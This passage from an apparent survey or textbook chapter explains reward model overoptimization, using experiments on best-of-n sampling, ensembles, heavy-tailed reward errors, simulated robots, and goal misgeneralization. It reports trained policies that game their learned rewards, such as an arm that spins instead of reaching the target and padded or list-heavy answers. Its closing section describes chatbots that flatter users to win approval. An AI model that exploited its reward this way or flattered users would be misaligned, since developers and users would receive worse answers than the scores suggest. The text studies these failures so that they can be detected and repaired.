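Best-of-$n$ sampling only selects among answers already generated, so it cannot produce causal Goodhart effects. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score fell under this method too, so the proxy must have given its highest scores to answers that were worse than some it scored slightly lower.

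A riddle from their experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how this happens. With 10 draws, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picks a description of a tornado with a gold score of −0.34, while the proxy's own score rises from 0.23 to 0.90. The tornado answer was possible from the start, and more sampling only made it more likely to appear. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds the same pattern in theory, showing that if a reward model is inaccurate among the answers it scores highest, results may look acceptable at a small divergence and collapse at a larger one.

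Best-of-$n$ sampling is a baseline for what selection alone does, so a lower gold score under reinforcement learning at the same proxy score could be a sign of padding. The gap that appeared early in training is only a hint of padding, because two policies with the same average proxy score can differ in the spread of their scores. If the gold score isn't linear in the proxy score, that difference alone can produce a gap.

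The higher peak that reinforcement learning reached later doesn't rule out padding either. The policy may have learned to give good answers that the reference policy seldom produces, and this gain could have hidden the harm from padding. The plots can't settle this because they don't record length or any other feature. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. With 30,000 draws for the riddle, the answer the proxy scores highest is about potholes, and the gold model gives it 0.55, more than it gives the sponge answer.

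### Repeated rounds and later replications

Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model at intervals. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, its final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

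The rounds add $\beta d \ln k$ and leave the part that depends on $\alpha$ unchanged. This agrees with the earlier example of equal padding, where each new round of labels and training lost the same amount of true value. The gains also shrink, because $\ln k$ grows by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, mostly in the first three, but some remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting each time from the original policy gave the best results.

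Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that starts each round where the previous one ended. This design did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. But each of their rounds was long enough to overoptimize, while the formula divides one distance into shorter steps. The experiment supports diminishing returns but is not a close test of the formula.

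Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the reference policy by more than

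$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. For example, with 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is 8.7 nats. Allowing the policy to diverge further does not raise the limit.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest achievable gold score grew roughly as a constant plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for $\ln M$ and 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. Its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Adding data is therefore an inefficient remedy, since doubling a gain proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ requires raising the number of comparisons to its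 fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting sampled answers exponentially according to their scores. Both methods only select among sampled answers, so the results describe overoptimization without any causal Goodhart. Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some reasoned before answering and others answered at once. At every size, the reward models that reasoned agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter gold judge on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reward models that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak gold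 Elo rating. With 4-billion-parameter reward models, that policy peaked at 961, while the policy trained with the reasoning model peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the comparison.

If the judges' errors were independent noise, the more accurate judge should have produced the better policy. The result suggests that which stories a judge gets wrong also matters. It does not show that the policies exploited a correlate. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and a smaller follow-up with another judge of quality was inconclusive.

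### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise can make true value fall if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table gives the probability that an answer is good when the independent error is normal with variance 1, and when it is heavy-tailed with a density proportional to $(1 + z^2/3)^{-2}$.

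| Score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 36% |
| 2 | 82% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 51% |

To score 100, a good answer needs an error of 99 and a bad one needs an error of 100. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, these errors are almost equally likely, so the score gives hardly any information about quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection eventually stops helping. If the error follows a power law, true value rises with stricter selection and then falls back to the average of unselected answers. In their illustration, this happens even though score and true value have an overall correlation of 0.99999. But if true value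 has a heavier tail than the error, the score remains an excellent guide among the highest-scoring answers.

Optimizing further can give worse answers than stopping earlier. But if true value is bounded and the error's density keeps decreasing at high values, independent error cannot make answers with sufficiently high scores worse on average than the reference policy's. The padding policy, by contrast, falls below the reference policy's average as soon as it starts to pad.

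*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. Under the reference policy, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and the average error of such answers is 1,500. A new policy that gives them one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 1.5, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013 nats. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. True value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the error were normal with variance 1, raising its average by 1.5 would take a divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

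Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They measured the tails of two openly available reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked approximately normal. They also searched for unusual texts with very high scores, but found none whose scores would outweigh their KL penalty. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavy tails.

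Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from dependence between error and true value. They give an example in which true value is normal with variance 1. Answers with true values between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other answers are scored without error. The error averages zero at every level of true value and has light tails. Yet most high scores belong to mediocre answers, since only those can have large errors. The average true value is 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3. At much higher scores the average rises again, but only toward 1, the upper limit of true value for the mediocre answers.

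Dependence does not always have this effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines a jointly normal true value and error with covariance $c$. When one keeps only answers that score above a high threshold $m$, their average true value is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z) + 2c}\; m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between score and true value. Stricter selection keeps raising true value on average if this covariance is positive, and lowers it from the start if the covariance is negative. A jointly normal distribution therefore cannot produce a rise followed by a fall under selection.

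The same paper couples true value with a heavy-tailed error so that the largest errors tend to occur in the worst answers. Strict selection then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. To predict the damage, a developer would therefore need to know which answers have the errors, as well as the tail of the reward model's scores.

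### Averaging more labels

A developer can test for random labeling mistakes by asking several people to judge each pair. If the noise in the equal-variance example came entirely from such mistakes, averaging nine independent labels per pair would reduce its variance to one ninth and raise the fraction in the formula from 0.5 to 0.9. The true value of the highest-scoring of 16 answers would rise from 1.25 to 1.68.

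If a reward model scores only length, collecting more labels on the same pairs would not fix it. The extra labels would give a more precise estimate of the association between length and judgment, but would not remove it.

But a lack of improvement from more labels does not prove causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues' labels had no random mistakes to average out, and their policies still overoptimized. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their study with random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels, and the peak gold score still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Labeling mistakes are evidently only one source of a reward model's error.

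### Ensembles and the errors they share

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, for example by averaging. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $S$ and an individual part $I$, and that the individual parts are independent. The variance of the average error of $m$ models is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{m}.$$

Averaging five reward models reduces the variance of their individual errors to one fifth but leaves their shared error unchanged. If every model adds 0.3 points for each unit of length, their average does too.

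Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much of their error reward models share. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text. From each, they trained five reward models, also with different seeds. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Many errors are therefore specific to one model, and combining the models' scores should reduce them.

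Ensembling reward models did help. With the largest reward models, choosing the best of many summaries with a single model gave a win rate of 85.3 percent over the reference policy. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and one with separately pretrained members reached 90 percent. In reinforcement learning, the evaluation score fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of separately pretrained models. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have made some of the same errors. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more overoptimization.

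Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the policies' behavior that the ensembles did not prevent:

- Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form, compared with 8 percent of the answers in the preference data.
- Policies trained on summary preferences doubled the length of their summaries.
- The same policies copied much longer passages from the source text.
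- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes. Some ensembles subtract a penalty when their members disagree, but this can't help with an error they all make.

The preference data explain some of these shared errors better than others. Labelers preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, so the reward models could have learned a weak association that optimization then exaggerated. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models must have come to favor them less directly, perhaps by extending some other pattern to answers unlike those in the data.

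An ensemble of reward models can separate errors specific to one model from errors they all share, but it can't separate causal Goodhart from other shared errors. If averaging models with different pretraining restores the true quality of the answers, individual errors were a large part of the problem. If all the models still give high scores to worsening answers, they may be rewarding a feature that correlates with quality without causing it, or they may all be failing on unfamiliar text.

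### Changing the feature alone

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to change only the suspected feature in ordinary answers from the reference policy. In the worked example, one unit of padding raises every answer's score by 0.3 and lowers its true value by 0.2. If the reward model's only error were independent noise, padding would raise some scores and lower others, and the average score would change only as much as the loss of true value explains.

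The test requires both the score and a separate measure of quality. If both rise together, the feature improves answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case, reported by Wahi (2026), in which the score rose but quality did not. A change to a model's prompt led it to imitate wording, which raised a measure of how well its explanations matched the desired ones from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model did not become more precise at its actual task, identifying defects.

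It is hard to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes, as the double-rewrite method for measuring a reward model's reliance on a feature showed. A positive result also shows only what would happen if the policy changed the feature. To show that causal Goodhart has occurred, a developer must also find that the trained policy changed the feature, and that its answers are worse than reference answers with the same amount of it.

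## How it differs from overfitting

A reward model *overfits* when it predicts its training comparisons better than fresh comparisons from the same source. Developers check for this by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This check does not detect reliance on a correlate of quality, such as length. If longer answers tend to be better in the training comparisons, they also tend to be better in the held-out ones, so a model that scores length predicts both about equally well. The length score in the earlier worked example did not overfit, but padding answers still lowered their true value.

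*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when location no longer indicated the shape. Geirhos and colleagues call location a *shortcut feature* because it works on new data from the same source but fails on different data, whereas an overfitting feature already fails on new data from the same source.

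*Reward misidentification* is the corresponding failure in a reward model. The model predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy optimized against its score behaves badly. The held-out comparisons resemble the training data, but the optimized policy's behavior may not.

### When reward models do overfit

Overfitting is a problem for reward models. During the development of InstructGPT, researchers observed that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after a single pass through the training data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute this to behaviors that appear in very few comparisons.

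Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have a true reward of 0. Labelers compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the single comparison favors C with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the model raises C's score further above A's, and nothing in the data limits the increase. A policy optimized against this score with little or no penalty will choose C.

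Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to having too few comparisons. In their example, more comparisons of A with C would solve the problem, because labelers would choose A about 73 percent of the time and the fitted scores would approach the true ones. But as shown earlier, more data of the same kind would not help a reward model that scores length.

### The robot experiments

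Tien and colleagues gave their reward models enough data to make overfitting an unlikely explanation. In *Reacher*, a simulated arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in *Itch Scratching*, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Each simulator comes with a reward function, which served as the true reward. Reacher's is the simplest:

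$$R = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where $p$ is a position and $a$ contains the torques at the two joints. The arm should get close to the target and use little force.

The researchers mixed random actions into a well-trained policy's behavior at rates from 0 to 100 percent to get trajectories of widely varying quality. The largest training set paired each of 324 trajectories with every other, giving $324 \times 323 / 2 = 52{,}326$ comparisons. The true reward determined every label. The test set paired 60 other trajectories the same way, giving 1,770 comparisons.

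The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Training stopped when the loss on a validation set had not improved for ten passes through the data. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
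|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Training and test accuracy are close, so overfitting can't explain the low success rates. The rates might instead be low because reinforcement learning failed to find the behavior that the learned reward scores highest. To check this, the researchers scored both policies with both rewards. In the next table, "learned policy" means the policy trained on the learned reward, and "true policy" means the one trained on the true reward.

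| Task | Learned reward of learned policy | Learned reward of true policy | True reward of learned policy | True reward of true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In every task, the learned reward scores the bad policy higher than the good one. Reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward, so the fault is in the reward. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learned reward had 94.3 percent test accuracy, but the learned policy earned a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for the true policy.

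The high test accuracy is less impressive than it looks because a model can achieve it by distinguishing competent movement from flailing. If each rate of random action contributed equally many trajectories, about five in six comparisons paired trajectories with different rates, and in those pairs one trajectory is usually much better. The test includes hardly any behavior that is unlike both competent movement and flailing.

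Overfitting can shrink as the training set grows while misidentification remains. With 780 comparisons, the Itch Scratching model had 97.4 percent accuracy in training and 86.9 percent on the test set, a gap of 10.5 points. With 52,326 comparisons, the gap was 2.6 points, but the success rate had risen only from zero to 1.3 percent. In Feeding, the gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.1 and the success rate rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, so more data helped greatly but did not solve the problem. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4 to 10 percent, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

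### What went wrong in each task

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high joint speeds had slightly higher true rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at ordinary speeds. If each unit of speed added 0.01 to the reward, for example, a speed of 5 would add 0.05 per step, but a speed of 300 would add 3. The model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both.

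Speed is a nuisance feature in this task, and the policy raised it directly, so this is causal Goodhart. It is also extremal Goodhart, because the policy reached speeds that were not in the reward model's training data. If the policy could not have moved so fast, the same faulty weight might have done little damage.

Feeding failed because of the signed distance described earlier. If the reward falls by one point for each centimeter from the mouth, a spoon 20 centimeters behind the mouth should score −20, the same as one 20 centimeters in front, but the signed distance gives it +20. The policy moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

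The reward model had learned the wrong function of a causal feature, which is extremal Goodhart without a nuisance feature.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model made both errors, giving weight to the movement of two of the robot's joints and scoring signed distances. The resulting policy turned the last section of the arm in circles while holding the tool near the itch. Real scratching requires the tool to touch the right area, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and press no harder than a set limit. The paper's title uses the term "causal confusion" for all of this, but only the spinning in Reacher and part of the Itch Scratching failure closely fit causal Goodhart.

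### Changing the inputs, the network and the labels

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. They began with *distractors*, or nuisance features, which in Reacher included the joint angles and speeds. Removing them all greatly improved the policy, and adding them back made it worse almost in proportion to their number. Held-out accuracy also rose slightly without them, so the data did contain some evidence against these features.

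Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, which is consistent with the main error there involving a causal feature. The researchers also estimated the KL divergence between the states and actions in the reward model's training data and those the policy later produced. Without distractors, this divergence fell from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but rose from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Policy performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest training set. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first rose and then dropped below that of the smallest network. On small training sets, larger networks produced worse policies and tended to have lower validation accuracy, which looks like ordinary overfitting.

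Errors in the labels had a larger effect. The researchers simulated several imperfect labelers:

- one chose at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model;
- one gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory;
- one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor;
- one reversed 10 percent of the labels.

The Bradley–Terry labeler disagreed with the true reward on fewer than 3 percent of pairs, because most trajectories differed a lot in quality. Reward models trained with this labeler, or with the one that skipped poor pairs, had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on error-free labels, but they led to far worse policies. Some models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that reached 98.5 percent. When the labels contained errors, adding comparisons made the results worse, even though the share of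 errors stayed the same. Distractors and label errors together did more harm than either alone.

Held-out accuracy therefore did not even rank the reward models correctly, and developers who relied on it to choose among them could have picked one of the worst. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where held-out accuracy is the standard way to choose between models.

Hiding the food from the reward model in Feeding had a clearer effect. The policy's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The estimated divergence from the training data rose from 4.7 to 45.7. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time even when it could not observe the food, so the policy did not need this information to act well, but the reward model needed it to learn what to reward.

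In Itch Scratching, none of the other changes (more data, larger networks, error-free labels and the removal of distractors) enabled the policy to scratch. Only the explicit indicator of a successful scratch, mentioned earlier, did so, and it also reduced the divergence from 15.6 to 8.6.

### Close to the true reward on the wrong states

The researchers also compared the learned rewards with the true reward directly, using a distance called EPIC from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Two reward functions can differ at every step and still favor the same policies, for instance if one adds a bonus for approaching the goal and takes it back for moving away. EPIC first removes such differences. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next:

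$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means perfect agreement up to scale, 1 means the rewards are exact opposites, and 0.707 means they are uncorrelated. The distance depends on the chosen transitions, so Tien and colleagues computed it twice for each reward model, once on the states in its training data and once on the states a policy visited while training against it.

| Learned reward | Distance on training states | Distance on policy's states |
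|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The larger network's extra capacity made it match the true reward more closely than the smaller network on the training states, but less closely on the states the policy visited. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.91 on the training states and zero on the policy's states, compared with 0.89 and 0.28 for the smaller network.

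The order also reverses for label errors, but the differences are slight. All four distances correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, and they are averages over three runs, so this pair alone is weak evidence. By contrast, when the food is hidden, the reward model is almost uncorrelated with the true reward even on its training states, so this comparison would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a policy.

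Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimizing the wrong one. But the limit is proportional to a factor $K$, which must be at least the largest ratio of a transition's frequency under the optimized policies to its frequency in the chosen set. If a policy spins an arm at speeds that almost never occur in the data, $K$ is enormous and the limit is too loose to be useful.

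*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type can bound the loss without such extra conditions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates the learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The distances in the table may therefore include some measurement error.

### HalfCheetah and the composition of the data

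In the HalfCheetah task, more data largely corrected the learned reward. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave 1,608 points to the policy trained on it and 1,101 to the policy trained on the true reward, so the worse runner scored higher. With 7,140 comparisons, the scores were nearly equal, at 684 and 676. With 52,326 comparisons, they were 191 and 816, so the better runner scored higher.

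The policy trained on this last reward still succeeded only 33 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the one trained on the true reward. A much higher-scoring policy existed, but reinforcement learning failed to find it, so the learned reward was not the main problem here. Tien and colleagues expect that longer or better-tuned training would fix this.

How well a reward model works depends on what behavior the comparisons show as well as on how many there are. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a HalfCheetah policy and a reward model together, collecting comparisons of the policy's behavior as it improved. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. With the same number of comparisons, training the original policy longer between rounds of comparison made that policy better but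 the new ones worse.

With longer training, most of the compared clips showed good running, and few showed the change from bad running to good. A new policy starts by moving badly, and the reward model had little data on bad movement. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the region of high reward. This is a looser use of "overfits", because the model might still predict new comparisons from the same collection of good clips well. Their experiment also shows that a policy trained alongside a reward model can behave well even if that reward model could not be used to train a new policy to do the same.

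### Two remedies that failed

Since the bad policies moved away from the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing that movement. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from a policy's states and actions, used its output to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted the estimate from the reward. They tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got even worse.

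The proposed explanation is that the policy also exploited the classifier used to estimate the KL penalty. The classifier stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy could find states that the classifier mislabeled as training data. A language model's KL penalty doesn't have this weakness, because developers can compute it from the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to each token. The failure is evidence against estimating the penalty with a classifier, not against KL penalties in general.

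They also tried labeling the policy's own behavior. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the original trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because labels on the spinning arm should teach the reward model not to reward spinning. The researchers describe the result as preliminary, and they tried only one schedule of labeling and training.

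All of these experiments used small networks whose inputs were lists of measurements such as positions and speeds. The labels came from a formula, and even the labelers' mistakes followed simple rules. Each condition had only three runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. Success in Feeding with the food visible was 60.3 percent in the main experiment but 97.3 percent in the test of hidden food. Small differences between conditions are therefore not convincing, though large ones, such as 1.3 percent against 97 percent in Itch Scratching, are.

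### Later studies with robots

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made cube size and color perfectly correlated within each training task. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same color in a given task. The researchers then swapped the colors. The table shows the accuracy of standard reward models, each trained on one task, with measurements or camera images as input.

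| Task and input | Familiar colors | Swapped colors |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, measurements | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Push, measurements | 100% | 98.7% |
| Pick, images | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push, images | 100% | 61.0% |
| Pull, images | 100% | 5.3% |

A model that used only color would score zero after the swap, so the Pull model with images came close to using color alone. The Push model with measurements learned to use size almost perfectly, even though color would have worked equally well in training. When two features fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on the form of the input and the task. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard method, which again distinguishes this failure from overfitting. The study was done entirely in simulation, and its main proposal, asking labelers for reasons, is one of the repairs discussed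 later.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a policy's rising success rate hid a rise in errors. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, the video-based reward model mentioned earlier. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1 percent. Training raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong openings by 10.9. When they trained the policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, correct openings rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6.

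Robometer had looked reliable. In the initial policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. But about 83 percent of the failures were attempts that made little progress, and these were easy to recognize. Against wrong openings, successes scored higher only 54 percent of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

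At the exact KL-penalized optimum with a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong openings 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32, so both became more common at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing.

This mechanism needs only selection among things the policy already does, so it is not causal Goodhart, although Luo and colleagues note that the training also created new behavior. Unlike in the spinning arm case, the mistake was already present before optimization, so a test on the right subset of attempts could reveal it. In a cube-stacking task, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

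The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials and succeeded in 10.8 percent. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent and succeeded in 17.5 percent, while policies trained on task completion opened the wrong drawer in 10 percent and succeeded in 20 percent. The number of trials was modest, and the estimated 14-point difference in wrong openings between the two kinds of trained policy has a margin of error of about 10 points.

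Other robot reward models do poorly even before anyone optimizes a policy. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on videos of real robots that people had scored. The models' rankings of pairs of attempts matched people's 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time for using tools. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and the predicted rewards kept rising.

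Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failed attempts in robot datasets, which mostly contain expert demonstrations. Their test data came from a different source than the models' training data, so low accuracy on it is not a sign of overfitting in the strict sense. Such a test can expose a shortcut because progress toward the goal no longer guarantees good behavior in the new data.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

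A policy can also go wrong even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy usually ran past it to the end, skillfully avoiding obstacles. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the reward only in training.

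Scoring the bad behavior with the reward used in training can distinguish a policy that learned the wrong goal from reward misidentification. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward is right and the policy learned the wrong goal. The spinning arm scored 45.0, far more than an arm that did the task properly, so the policy pursued the learned reward and the reward was wrong. Better reinforcement learning would make the arm spin faster. Correcting the reward function would not change the CoinRun policy's training, because that reward was already right.

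In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the failure from a simple loss of ability. In one of their examples, a policy learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the policy's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the policy followed the partner competently and received repeated penalties.

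In another example, only the length of the game changed. A policy had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful throughout. In games of 200 steps, the policy often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem.

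Both goal misgeneralization and reward misidentification can begin with features that usually occur together in training. Varied data can help with both. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels made the policy much more likely to pursue it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats reward confusion as causal confusion during reward learning, and lists goal misgeneralization as another possible result of causal confusion.

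*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and a chatbot learns to write bulleted lists because lists made its answers longer in training. On questions where a list makes the answer shorter, the chatbot would score poorly and perhaps serve the user poorly too. Correcting only the reward model's bias toward length might not stop the chatbot from writing lists.

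A remedy for goal misgeneralization may do nothing for a wrong reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best it could have earned. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 2 percent of levels, a policy that ignores it loses at most 0.2 of its 10 points on average, and approximately optimal training may not eliminate this loss. But the policy's regret in those levels can reach the full 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is measured against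 the given reward, so if that reward favored spinning an arm, a policy with low regret would spin it.

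## When the correlate sways the labelers themselves

The spinning robot arm earned a high learned reward, but anyone who compared it with an arm reaching for its target would have rejected it. Reward models are harder for people to correct when the feature that the policy increases also affects their own judgment. A chatbot that flatters its users may get a high score from the reward model and real approval from the users without giving better answers.

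### Accompanying and swaying features

An *accompanying feature* predicts judgments only because it occurs alongside something people care about. In the causal graph for length, thoroughness has arrows to both length and true value, and only true value has an arrow to the judgment. A *swaying feature* has its own arrow to the judgment. Flattery, for example, can make a labeler choose an answer without making the answer better.

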